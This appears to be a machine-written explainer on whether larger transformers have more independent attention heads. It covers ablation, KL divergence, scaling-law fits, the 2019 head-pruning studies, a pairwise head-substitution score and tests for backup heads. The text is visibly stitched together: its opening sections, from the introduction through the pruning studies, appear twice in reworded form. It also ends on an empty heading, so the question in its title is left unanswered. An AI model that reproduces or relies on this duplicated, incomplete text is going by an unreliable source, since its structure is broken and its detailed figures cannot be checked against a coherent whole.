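# Functional redundancy and model size in transformers: do larger models have more independent parts?

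## What does redundancy mean inside a transformer?

A transformer is a type of neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or, in image models, patches of a picture) and produces a prediction. Almost all current large language models are transformers, and they predict the next token of a text. A transformer has many parts of a few kinds, some working in parallel and others in sequence. Since 2019 researchers have known that they can remove a surprising number of these parts from a trained model with little harm to it. A part is functionally redundant to the degree that other parts can supply its effect on the output. How redundancy changes with size is a complicated question, because larger models have more parts and perform better, but each added part improves them less.

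### The parts of a transformer

The model begins by turning each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Every later step adds something to this vector, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. A layer makes its additions through a set of attention heads and then a feed-forward block. Leaving out some rescaling, the sum for one layer is:

stream after the layer = stream before it + outputs of its attention heads + output of its feed-forward block

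An attention head carries information from one position in the text to another. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes how a head in a language model reads the residual streams at the current position and all earlier ones. The head computes a score for each position, converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to average transformed versions of the vectors at these positions. A final matrix multiplication turns the average into a vector that is added to the residual stream at the current position.

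The feed-forward block is a two-layer network that transforms the vector at each position separately. These blocks hold about two-thirds of a model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026). However, the most direct evidence on redundancy concerns attention heads, which belong to the other third.

A transformer's depth is its number of layers, and its width is the length of the vector in the residual stream. Designers usually divide the width among the heads of a layer, so a wider model has more heads, larger heads, or both. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by one more matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. *Failure by Interference* (2025) traces the path from input tokens to a probability for each possible next token.

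Components in different layers affect one another only through the residual stream, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) sets out formally. The stream carries a sum of contributions, and later layers receive only the total. If two different sets of contributions add up to the same vectors, every later layer behaves identically, so one component can in principle do another's work. Because the contributions are added, an experimenter can easily switch off a head by setting its term to zero and running the rest of the model as before, which is called an ablation.

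### Loss, KL divergence and the scaling law

Two yardsticks measure what an ablation does. The loss compares the model with real text: it is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares the altered model with the original one. For an original distribution P and an altered distribution Q over the possible next tokens *x*,

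KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(*x*) ln [P(*x*)/Q(*x*)]

Suppose the intact model gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and an ablation changes them to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The divergence is about 0.085. It would be zero if nothing had changed. Researchers treat it as a distance between distributions, but strictly it isn't one, because swapping the two distributions gives 0.092. The divergence can also be positive when the loss falls. If the next token was the second candidate, the ablation lowered the loss on that token by raising its probability from 0.2 to 0.3, but the divergence is still 0.085.

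Across models of different sizes, the loss falls in a regular way. Hoffmann and colleagues proposed the following formula in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

L = A/N^a + B/D^b + L0

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and L0 the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Using 240 runs reconstructed from a published graph, they obtained A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43, b = 0.3658 and L0 = 1.8172. With the amount of data held fixed, only the first term changes as the model grows:

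| Parameters | Size term A/N^a | Drop from the row above | Drop per billion parameters added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.357 | | |
| 10 billion | 0.160 | 0.197 | 0.0219 |
| 100 billion | 0.072 | 0.088 | 0.0010 |

Every tenfold increase in N multiplies the size term by about 0.45. This power law has diminishing returns because each tenfold step starts from a smaller remainder than the last and adds ten times as many parameters. A parameter added in the second step therefore lowers the loss by about one twenty-second as much as one added in the first.

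The exact figures are somewhat uncertain. The bottom row is an extrapolation, since the largest models used in the fit had a little over 16 billion parameters. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports a refit with nearly the same constants, but also that more flexible regression methods fit the data better than the formula does. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the error to adding the first two terms, which implies that model size and data act independently. The resulting errors reach several percent when one is very large relative to the other, and *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) also reports a poor fit at such extremes. The diminishing returns do not depend on the formula. When Videau and colleagues estimated the slope of the loss directly from a grid of training runs, it shrank roughly as N^−1.3, close to the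 N^−1.35 that the constants above imply.

A scaling law describes a curve but doesn't explain what causes it. Added components may increasingly repeat work that existing components already do. But the curve could look the same if every new component did something new that was rarer and less useful than what came before. Distinguishing these possibilities requires looking inside the model and deciding beforehand what counts as repeated work.

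### Unimportant, similar or replaceable

Researchers have called a component redundant because the output hardly changes without it, because it resembles another component, or because another component can do its work. Small examples show that a component can meet one of these criteria without meeting another.

An attention head can be important and have an output unlike another head's, yet still be replaceable by that head. Suppose a residual stream has just two numbers, and later layers use only their sum. Head 1 adds (1, 0) and head 2 adds (0, 1). The cosine similarity of these outputs, the usual measure of how alike two vectors are, is 0. Together, the heads add 2 to the sum. Removing head 1 halves that contribution, but doubling head 2's output restores it, so the later layers behave as before.

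Now suppose that the later layers use only the second number. Head 3 adds (10, 1) and head 4 adds (10, 0). The two outputs are almost identical by cosine similarity (0.995), but only head 3 affects the later layers, because head 4's second number is 0. For the same reason, rescaling head 4 cannot reproduce head 3's effect.

Importance also misleads when one head can back up another. If the later layers in the example of heads 1 and 2 respond only to whether the sum reaches 1, removing either head changes nothing, but removing both destroys the output. Testing the heads one at a time would therefore make both look unimportant. Kadem and Zheng (2026) raise this as a general difficulty in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, a review of ablation methods. Removing a component can have little effect either because the component is idle or because it is vital but has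 a backup.

Real heads seem to behave much like these examples. *Effective Does Not Mean Useful* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured substitution directly, as the fraction of the damage from removing one head that is undone by rescaling one other head. Using 12 images and 72 heads of an image model, the study ranked five possible substitutes for each head and compared those rankings with rankings by similarity. Similarity of parameters, of attention patterns and of outputs had almost no correlation with actual substitution, with rank correlations between −0.005 and 0.018. An importance score did somewhat better, at 0.24. The sample is small, and five candidates make for a coarse ranking, but a real connection between similarity and substitution ought to have been detectable in 861 rankings.

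### The pruning studies of 2019

Two papers on pruning, the permanent removal of components from a trained model, made redundancy among heads a research subject. Both mainly studied translation models with the older two-part design, in which an encoder processes the source sentence and a decoder produces the translation. They scored translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100.

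Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, switched off heads one at a time in an English–French translation model. Of the 96 self-attention heads in the encoder, only 8 changed the BLEU score by a statistically significant amount when removed, and removing 4 of those 8 improved it. The researchers called the other heads "redundant given the rest of the model". The qualifier matters because the rest of the model may contain the backup. They then cut layers down to their single best head. This barely lowered the score for most layers, but for the last layer of attention from decoder to encoder, it lowered the score by 13.5 points out of 36.

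Most heads could be removed individually with little effect, but far fewer could be removed together. Without retraining, Michel and colleagues could prune about 20% of all heads from the translation model, and about 40% from BERT, a model that Google trained to fill in missing words, before performance noticeably fell. Beyond that point it fell sharply. Heads that back each other up would produce this pattern, but so would many small, separate losses adding up, and the two explanations can't be distinguished from a pruning curve.

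Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, went much further by letting the model adapt. They took a trained English–Russian model, gave each encoder head a gate (a multiplier that training could push to zero), and continued training with a penalty for every open gate. On a standard translation dataset, they removed 38 of 48 encoder heads and BLEU fell by 0.15. On film subtitles, an easier task, they removed all but 4 heads and BLEU fell by 0.25. The heads that remained longest had recognisable functions, such as attending to the neighbouring word or linking a verb to its subject.

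The gap between the two papers comes largely, I think it is fair to infer, from the retraining.

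## What does redundancy mean inside a transformer?

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or, in image models, patches of a picture) and produces a prediction. Almost all current large language models are transformers, and they predict the next token of a text. A transformer has many parts of a few kinds, some working in parallel and others in sequence. Since 2019 researchers have known that they can remove a surprising number of these parts from a trained model with little harm. Functional redundancy is the degree to which other parts can supply a given part's effect on the output. How it changes with size is hard to determine, because larger models have more parts and perform better, yet gain less from each added part.

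### The parts of a transformer

The model begins by turning each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Every later step adds something to this vector, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. A layer makes its additions through a set of attention heads and then a feed-forward block. Leaving out some rescaling, the sum for one layer is:

stream after the layer = stream before it + outputs of its attention heads + output of its feed-forward block

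An attention head carries information from one position in the text to another. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes a language model's attention head as taking in the residual streams at the current position and all earlier ones. The head computes a score for each position, converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and uses them to average transformed versions of the vectors at those positions. It then multiplies the average by another matrix to fit the residual stream and adds the result to the stream at the current position.

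The feed-forward block is a two-layer network that transforms the vector at each position separately. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), these blocks hold about two-thirds of a model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). However, the most direct evidence on redundancy concerns attention heads, which belong to the other third.

A transformer's depth is its number of layers, and its width is the length of the vector in the residual stream. Designers usually divide the width among the heads of a layer, so a wider model has more heads, larger heads, or both. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by one more matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. *Failure by Interference* (2025) gives equations for the whole path from input tokens to next-token probabilities.

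Components in different layers affect one another only through the residual stream, which *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition. The stream carries the sum of their contributions, so if two different sets of contributions add up to the same vectors, every later layer behaves identically. This is why one component can in principle substitute for another. The sum also makes it easy to ablate, or switch off, a head: an experimenter sets its term to zero and runs the rest of the model as before.

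### Loss, KL divergence and the scaling law

Two yardsticks measure what an ablation does. The loss compares the model with real text: it is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares the altered model with the original one. For an original distribution P and an altered distribution Q over the possible next tokens *x*,

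KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(*x*) ln [P(*x*)/Q(*x*)]

Suppose the intact model gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and an ablation changes them to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The KL divergence is about 0.085; it would be zero if nothing had changed. Researchers treat it as a distance between distributions, although strictly it is not one, because swapping the two distributions gives about 0.092. Divergence and loss can also disagree about the effect of an ablation. If the second candidate was the token that came next, the ablation lowered the loss on that token by raising its probability from 0.2 to 0.3, but the divergence is still about 0.085.

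Across models of different sizes, the loss falls in a regular way. Hoffmann and colleagues proposed the following formula in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

L = A/N^a + B/D^b + L0

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and L0 the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. From 240 runs that they read off a published graph, they obtained A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43, b = 0.3658 and L0 = 1.8172. If the amount of data stays fixed, only the first term changes as the model grows:

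| Parameters | Size term A/N^a | Drop from the row above | Drop per billion parameters added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.357 | | |
| 10 billion | 0.160 | 0.197 | 0.0219 |
| 100 billion | 0.072 | 0.088 | 0.0010 |

Under this power law, every tenfold increase in N multiplies the size term by the same factor, about 0.45. Returns diminish because each tenfold step reduces a smaller remainder than the last and adds ten times as many parameters. On average, a parameter added in the second step lowers the loss by about one twenty-second as much as one added in the first.

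The exact figures are uncertain. The largest models behind the fit had a little over 16 billion parameters, so the bottom row is an extrapolation. A refit in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) gave nearly the same constants, but more flexible regression methods predicted held-out runs better than the formula did. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the error to adding the first two terms, which implies that model size and data act independently. The resulting errors reach several percent when one is very large relative to the other, and the fit in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) is also poor at such extremes. The diminishing returns do not depend on the formula. When Videau and colleagues estimated the slope of the loss directly from a grid of training runs, it shrank roughly as N^−1.3, close to the N^−1.35 that the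 constants above imply.

A scaling law describes how loss falls as models grow, but it doesn't explain why the gains shrink. The added components may increasingly repeat work that existing components already do. Or each new component may do something new that is needed less often and is less useful than what came before. Both explanations could produce the same curve, so telling them apart requires defining repeated work and then looking inside the model.

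### Unimportant, similar or replaceable

Researchers have called a component redundant for three different reasons: the output hardly changes without it, it resembles another component, or another component can do its work. Small examples show that a component can meet one of these criteria and fail another.

Suppose a residual stream has only two numbers, and the later layers use only their sum. Head 1 adds (1, 0) and head 2 adds (0, 1). The usual measure of similarity between vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 for these two outputs. Removing head 1 halves the sum from 2 to 1, but doubling the output of head 2 restores it to 2, and the later layers then behave as they did before. So a head can matter and still be completely replaceable by another head whose output has no similarity to its own by this measure.

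Now suppose that the later layers use only the second number. Head 3 adds (10, 1) and head 4 adds (10, 0). The two outputs are almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.995, but only head 3 changes the number that the later layers use. Rescaling head 4's output can't reproduce this effect because its second number stays 0.

Importance can also mislead when one head backs up another. Suppose the later layers respond only to whether the sum of heads 1 and 2 reaches 1. Removing either head now changes nothing, but removing both destroys the output. Testing the heads one at a time would therefore make both look unimportant. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026), a review of ablation methods, raises this as a general difficulty. Removing a component may have little effect either because the component is idle or because it is vital but has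 a backup.

Real heads seem to behave like these examples, in that similarity is a poor guide to whether one head can replace another. In *Effective Does Not Mean Useful*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured substitution directly, as the fraction of the damage from removing one head that rescaling one other head undoes. Using 12 images and 72 heads of an image model, they ranked five possible substitutes for each head and compared this ranking with rankings by similarity. Similarity of parameters, attention patterns and outputs all had rank correlations with actual substitution close to zero, between −0.005 and 0.018. An importance score did somewhat better, at 0.24. The sample is small and five candidates make for a coarse ranking, but a strong connection between similarity and replaceability should have shown up in 861 rankings.

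### The pruning studies of 2019

Two papers on pruning, the permanent removal of components from a trained model, made redundancy among heads a research subject. Both mainly studied translation models of the older two-part design, in which an encoder processes the source sentence and a decoder produces the translation. Both used BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that measures a translation's overlap with human translations.

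Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, switched off heads one at a time in an English–French translation model. Of the 96 self-attention heads in the encoder, only 8 changed the BLEU score by a statistically significant amount when removed, and 4 of those 8 removals improved it. They called most heads "redundant given the rest of the model", a necessary qualification because other parts of the model may compensate for a missing head. They then reduced layers to their single best head. This barely lowered the score for most layers, but for the last layer of attention from decoder to encoder, the score fell by 13.5 points from a baseline of 36.

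When Michel and colleagues pruned many heads together without retraining, they could remove about 20% of all heads from the translation model, and about 40% from BERT, a model that Google trained to fill in missing words, before performance noticeably fell. Beyond that point it fell sharply. Many heads that could be removed individually therefore could not all be removed together. This could be because heads back each other up or because many small, separate losses add up, and a pruning curve cannot distinguish the two explanations.

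In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) took pruning much further by letting the model adapt to it. They started with a trained English–Russian model, gave each encoder head a gate (a multiplier that training could push to zero), and continued training with a penalty for every nonzero gate. On a standard translation dataset, they removed 38 of 48 encoder heads and BLEU fell by 0.15. On film subtitles, an easier task, they removed all but 4 heads and BLEU fell by 0.25. The heads that remained longest had recognisable functions, such as attending to the neighbouring word or linking a verb to its subject.

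Retraining probably explains much of the gap between the two papers. When Michel and colleagues cut the encoder's self-attention to 20% of its heads without further training, BLEU dropped from 36 to around 30. Voita and colleagues, who did retrain, kept about the same fraction and lost almost nothing, though they used a different model and language pair. They also found that as heads were removed, remaining heads that had attended to neighbouring words began to track syntax as well. The model as it stands is functionally redundant only where one head can already perform another's function, without having to learn it through retraining.

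Voita and colleagues pruned a model from 144 attention heads of all types to 26, and its BLEU score fell from 29.6 to 28.90. A new model trained from the start with the same 26 heads reached only 28.41. The extra heads seem to have helped the original model learn, even though it later did nearly as well without them.

### Number and share

Neither paper set out to compare models of different sizes, and the percentage of removable heads is not enough for that comparison. For example, a small model might have 10 heads per layer, 8 of which do something that no other head can do, while a large model has 40 heads per layer, 24 of which do. The large model has three times as many independent heads per layer, but their share is 60% rather than 80%. One researcher could correctly report that the larger model has more independent structure, and another that it is more redundant.

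Chen and colleagues found a case of this divergence. They trained language models with identical parameter counts, depth and width, and varied only how many heads they split each layer's attention into. They estimated that the heads filled 5.7 separate roles with 6 heads per layer and 20.9 with 24, but as a share of the heads, the estimate fell from 0.95 to 0.87. The model had not grown, and each of the 24 heads was a quarter as wide as each of the 6, so the case also shows how much such counts depend on the choice of unit.

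Asking whether larger transformers have more independent parts therefore raises two questions. The first is whether the number of independent parts grows with the model. The second is whether their share of all the parts also grows, or shrinks. If it shrinks, each new part adds less than one part's worth of new function.

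## How can one test whether one attention head can stand in for another?

Counting independent heads requires a test of whether one head can replace another. Chen and colleagues proposed the most direct test so far, Conditional Functional Substitutability (CFS), in a September 2026 preprint. They remove one head, scale another head in the same layer up or down, and measure how much of the damage this undoes.

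### How CFS works

An experimenter can multiply any head's output by a factor before the layer adds it to the residual stream. A factor of 1 leaves the head as it was, and a factor of 0 removes it. To score head *j* as a substitute for head *i* on one input, Chen and colleagues take four steps:

1. Run the intact model and record its output probabilities.
2. Set head *i*'s factor to 0 and compute the KL divergence from the intact model's output. This is the removal damage, D_drop.
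3. Keep head *i* off and try a range of factors between 0 and 3 for head *j*, leaving all other heads alone.
4. Take the smallest divergence, D_best, and compute S = 1 − D_best/D_drop.

Suppose that removing head *i* causes a divergence of 0.010. Scaling head *j* by 1.5 lowers the divergence to 0.007, and scaling it by 1.8 lowers it to 0.006, but at 2.2 the divergence rises again to 0.008. D_best is then 0.006 and S is 0.4, which means that rescaling head *j* reversed 40% of the increase in divergence. A score of 1 means full recovery. In the earlier example where later layers used only the sum of two numbers, S is 1 because doubling head 2 fully made up for the loss of head 1.

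The divergence compares predicted probabilities for 1,000 image classes in image models, for masked words in BERT, and for the next token in language models. These divergences are not comparable, so Chen and colleagues compare different kinds of models using S, which is a fraction. For each input, they exclude heads whose removal causes a divergence of 0.00001 or less, because dividing by such a small number would make S unstable.

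They also compute S separately for each input before averaging, so inputs where removal does little damage count as much as inputs where it does a lot. In one test on an image model, removing a head caused an average divergence of 0.0115, and the best of five substitutes at its best factor reduced that to 0.0038. Total damage fell by 67%, but the average S was only 0.37, evidently because the substitutes recovered a larger fraction of the damage on inputs where removal did more.

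### From pairs of heads to a whole layer

CFS gives one number for each ordered pair of heads on each input. Chen and colleagues condense these numbers into four scores. To illustrate the scores, suppose a layer has three heads, A, B and C. Heads A and B can replace each other at S = 0.8, and no substitution involving C recovers anything.

Raw Oracle is the average score of the best available substitute for each head. The best scores here are 0.8, 0.8 and 0, so Raw Oracle is 0.53. "Oracle" means that the experimenter picks each substitute after seeing how well every candidate does, which nobody could do when running the model normally.

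Raw Oracle tends to be higher in larger layers because it picks the best substitute from more candidates. Suppose that any other head has a 10% chance of being a substitute with S = 0.8 and a 90% chance of having S = 0. Raw Oracle would then average 0.55 in a layer of 12 heads and 0.73 in a layer of 24, even though individual heads are no better as substitutes in the larger layer. Matched-2 removes this advantage by giving every head only two candidates and averaging over all possible pairs. In this example, it would be 0.15 in both layers. In the layer with heads A, B and C, each head has only two candidates, so Matched-2 equals Raw Oracle.

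Functional coverage (Cover/H) is the smallest share of a layer's heads that can stand in for all of them. Each head must either be in the retained set or have a substitute there that reaches a chosen threshold, which is 0.5 for the comparison of image models. At that threshold, heads A and C are enough because A can replace B, but no single head is enough, so coverage is 2/3. At a threshold of 0.9, all three heads would be needed, making coverage 3/3.

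Effective functional rank avoids the threshold. Chen and colleagues put the scores into a square table with 1s on the diagonal:

| Removed head | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| B | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

They then compute the table's singular values, which show how strongly it stretches space along each of its main directions. Here they are 1.8, 1 and 0.2. Dividing each by their sum gives shares *p* of 0.6, 0.333 and 0.067, and the effective rank is

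exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*) = exp(0.853) ≈ 2.35

The rank would be 3 if the three heads could not replace each other at all, and 1 if they were perfect substitutes. Dividing the rank of 2.35 by the number of heads gives a Rank/H of 0.78.

Rank/H depends on the number of heads, so it can't be compared directly between layers with different numbers of heads. Suppose every head in a layer can replace every other at S = 0.2. Rank/H is then 0.96 with 3 heads, 0.86 with 12 and 0.84 with 16, even though S is the same. Coverage also depends on the number of heads, because with more heads there are more chances that one passes the threshold. Matched-2 is the only one of the four scores that corrects for this. Rank/H also falls when heads are unimportant. A head whose removal does too little damage to count gets a row of zeros, even on the diagonal, where the entry would otherwise be 1, so it adds no role of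 its own.

### How the scores behave

Similarity between heads barely predicts S, as the near-zero correlations reported earlier showed. Taylor importance, the score that reached a correlation of 0.24, estimates a head's importance from how steeply the loss changes as the head's factor moves slightly away from 1. In a separate image model, DeiT-S, Chen and colleagues trained predictors of S on internal measurements. Predictors given only information available up to the heads' outputs reached rank correlations with S of 0.26 to 0.28. One given a measure of how sensitive the rest of the network was to each head reached 0.47. Both results fit the idea behind CFS that whether two heads are interchangeable depends on what later layers do with their outputs.

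The test on 72 heads and 12 images also separated two choices that raise S, the choice of substitute and the choice of factor:

| Substitute | Factor | Average S |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed head | Not adapted to the image | 0.0015 |
| Best of five for each image | Not adapted to the image | 0.12 |
| One fixed head | Best for each image | 0.22 |
| Best of five for each image | Best for each image | 0.37 |

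Tuning the factor helped more than picking the right head. When Chen and colleagues chose the substitute at random or by a conventional rule and then tuned its factor, it recovered 0.20 to 0.26 on average, so almost any head could provide most of the main reported recovery of 0.37. The best of five heads must score at least as high as any other choice from the same five, so only the size of its lead is informative.

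The best substitute for a head changes from image to image. Chen and colleagues present this as evidence that substitution depends on the input, but choosing at random from the five candidates would produce about as much variation. Over 32 images, the most frequent best substitute for a typical head ranked first on 31% of them, compared with about 29% under random choice. Nearly every candidate ranked first at least once. Between two different images, the best substitute was the same for a median of 17% of heads, compared with about 20% by chance.

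Slightly changing an image's colours left the best substitute the same for 83% of heads, and flipping the image horizontally left it the same for 50%, so the choice of substitute isn't just measurement noise. The full tables of scores also correlated at 0.33 between different images, so some pairs are consistently better than others. But a typical head in this model doesn't have one particular head that can stand in for it.

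Substitution can also work better in one direction than in the other. Across 5,760 comparisons, the median gap between the two directions was 0.08, and a quarter of the gaps exceeded 0.18. In only 3.9% of comparisons, substituting one head for the other recovered more than 0.10 while the reverse substitution recovered nothing.

Chen and colleagues promise to release their code when the paper is accepted. As of early October 2026, neither the code nor an independent replication appears to be public.

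### Rescaling without replacement

S measures only the gain from changing head *j*. At a factor of 1, head *j* runs exactly as it did in the intact model, and S is 0 by construction. The gain can come from turning head *j* down as well as up, so S is a looser measure than the fraction of one head's work that another can do.

Suppose that head 5 adds 1 to a number that later layers use and head 6 subtracts 1, so that together they contribute 0. Removing head 5 leaves a contribution of −1. Removing head 6 as well brings it back to 0, so S is 1. But head 6 could not stand in for head 5, because it did the opposite. The model recovers because the two heads' contributions had cancelled out, and this kind of recovery, called compensation, is not evidence that the heads are interchangeable.

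A short calculation, which Chen and colleagues don't give, shows that the problem is general. Let *e_i* be the change that head *i* makes to the model's final scores before they become probabilities. Removing the head shifts those scores by −*e_i*, and setting head *j*'s factor to α shifts them by (α − 1)*e_j*. If the shifts are small, they roughly add, and the KL divergence is about half the squared length of the total, where the length gives more weight to likely outcomes:

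D(α) ≈ ½ ‖(α − 1)*e_j* − *e_i*‖²

This is smallest at α = 1 + cos θ · ‖*e_i*‖/‖*e_j*‖, where θ is the angle between the two effects. If that factor lies between 0 and 3, then

S ≈ cos² θ

S is therefore approximately the squared cosine similarity between the two heads' effects on the output, rather than between their outputs inside the layer. Squaring removes the sign, so two heads score 1 whether their effects are identical or opposite. Only the factor distinguishes these cases, since it is above 1 for identical effects and below 1 for opposite ones. Chen and colleagues don't report how often the best factor was below 1, so for now their scores are best read as an upper limit on how well a single head in the same layer can replace another. Repeating the search with only factors above 1 would resolve this with little extra work.

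Heads that work against a model's performance do exist. *Causal Head Gating* describes a method that learns a multiplier for every head in Llama 3 models and sorts the heads by whether they help with a task, interfere with it or are irrelevant to it. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) measured two heads in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, that push the model away from the correct answer. It is unknown how often such a head and a helpful one in the same layer would pass for substitutes under CFS.

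The same approximation may explain why almost any head with a tuned factor recovers a fifth of the damage. If a model had only two possible outputs, each head could only push the probability up or down. All effects would lie on one line, and nearly any head could replace any other if the range of factors allowed it. In an image model with 1,000 classes, effects can vary in many more directions, but on a given image only a few classes may have much probability. Random directions in a space of *d* dimensions have an average squared cosine of 1/*d*, so chance alone would give a score of 0.2 if about five directions mattered. Any model to which CFS is applied may have a baseline of this kind, and it could differ from one model to another.

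The limits on the factor probably also cause some of the asymmetry between directions. Head *j* can add at most twice its normal effect, so a head with a strong effect can easily make up for one with a weak effect, but not the reverse.

### Removing several heads at once

CFS tests one removal at a time, and substitutions that work individually may fail when combined. Suppose that heads 1 to 4 all have the same effect. Head 4 can replace any one of the others if its output is multiplied by 2. To replace all three at once, it would need a factor of 4, which is outside the range that Chen and colleagues tried. Later layers might also respond differently to such a large output from one head. A coverage of 1/4 would therefore not show that someone could delete three-quarters of the heads.

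To see what joint removal does, Chen and colleagues took the last layer of ViT-B/16, an image model with 12 heads per layer. They tried every possible way of keeping 3, 6 or 9 heads on 448 images, which took 611,072 runs. For each image they picked the subset whose output was closest to the intact model's, and compared it with the subset that Taylor importance would keep:

| Heads kept | Subsets tried | KL divergence, best subset | KL divergence, Taylor subset | Reduction |
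|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 12 | 220 | 0.081 | 0.212 | 61.6% |
| 6 of 12 | 924 | 0.013 | 0.051 | 74.8% |
| 9 of 12 | 220 | 0.0026 | 0.0138 | 81.3% |

With only 3 heads left, the model gave the same top prediction as the intact model on 96.9% of images using the best subset, and on 93.8% using the Taylor subset. Importance is a poor guide to which heads to keep together. But this experiment does not validate CFS, because it involves no pairwise scores and no rescaling. The best subset was also picked by exhaustive search after seeing the results, so it could not do worse than a subset chosen by another method from the same options. The results show how much a better selection method could improve on the Taylor subset in one layer of one model.

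Chen and colleagues then trained a small network to predict CFS from the state entering that layer and choose which heads to keep for each image. The resulting divergence was 43% to 49% lower than with Taylor importance, but classification accuracy did not differ reliably. The method does not yet reduce running time because the software still computes the heads it switches off.

Some of that network's training examples had many heads turned off at once. When the network was trained without these examples, the divergence was 12% higher with 6 heads kept and 25% higher with 9, which suggests that pairwise scores miss some of the effects of turning off several heads together.

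### Tests without rescaling

In CFS the experimenter adjusts the substitute. A trained model can also compensate by itself, because removing a head changes the residual stream that later layers receive, and they may respond to the change. CFS largely doesn't measure this effect, which is called self-repair. All heads in a layer read the same input, so removing head *i* doesn't change the output of head *j* in the same layer. The outputs of heads in later layers can change, but D_drop already includes their response. If a later head makes up for the loss completely, D_drop is close to zero and head *i* is left out of the average. The most redundant heads may therefore never receive a CFS score.

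*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for backup heads. The researchers remove a candidate head from the intact model and measure how much the output changes. Then they remove a chosen set of primary heads, remove the candidate as well, and measure the additional change. The candidate is a backup if removing it has a larger effect once the primary heads are gone.

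One test used a well-studied task in GPT-2 small. A sentence mentions two people and then repeats one of the names, and the model should continue with the other name. Three heads do most of the copying of the correct name to the output, and earlier research had identified eight backups for them. Removing the three primary heads lowered the model's preference for the correct name only from 2.57 to 2.29, because the backups' contribution roughly tripled. Removing the primary heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

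The growth score distinguished the eight known backups well from the other candidate heads. A randomly chosen backup scored higher than a randomly chosen other candidate 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact model. Removing heads shrinks the residual stream, and the model's normalisation steps then scale up what remains, which could make any head seem to gain importance. Gong and colleagues therefore held the normalisation fixed at its original values. The backups kept about 80% of their growth, and the 94% figure rose to 98%.

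*The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, however, examined four backup heads that resemble the primary ones and found that each had about the same effect whether or not the primary heads were present. That study measured average effects on the task, while Gong and colleagues measured the size of the change in the whole output distribution, so some heads may count as backups by one test and not the other. Gong and colleagues also compared the growth score with a direct measure of repair in 12 cases, some from this task and some from a task with repeated tokens. The two measures agreed only weakly, with an average rank correlation of 0.12.

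Joint removal is also easy to misread. When two heads back each other up, as in the earlier example, removing both does more damage than the sum of the damages from removing each alone. When a task needs both heads, the joint damage is less than the sum, because removing either one already ruins the task. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which studies a small transformer for particle physics, treats joint damage below the sum as the sign of redundancy. The three pairs of heads that showed this most strongly also had very similar outputs, with cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.95. This pattern fits heads that are both needed at least as well as heads that can replace each other, so although it appears to contradict the finding that similarity doesn't predict substitution, I don't think it counts for much against CFS.

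*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) separates redundancy from cooperation more carefully. It covers ten heads of GPT-2 small in the task with two names, and replaces a removed head's output with its average, not with zero. Groups of heads with the same role were mostly redundant, so in this case sharing a role did go with being replaceable. The strongest cooperation was between two heads with different roles, which together suppress the wrong answer in a way that neither does alone.

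For whole layers too, the result depends on the test. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) compares two tests that involve no tuning. The replacement test copies one layer's parameters over another's, so that the model runs one layer twice and the other not at all. The interchange test swaps the positions of the two layers, so that both still run. Only the replacement test measures whether one layer can do another's work, but the interchange test was sometimes better for choosing which layers to delete. In Qwen3-8B, deleting three layers chosen by replacement scores raised perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by 48%. Choosing them by interchange scores raised it by only 10% to 15%, depending on how far apart the deleted layers were. In Llama-3.1-8B, a model of about the same size, the two tests selected different layers, but deleting them raised perplexity by almost the same amount, 39% and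 40%.

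## Do larger models contain more interchangeable attention heads?

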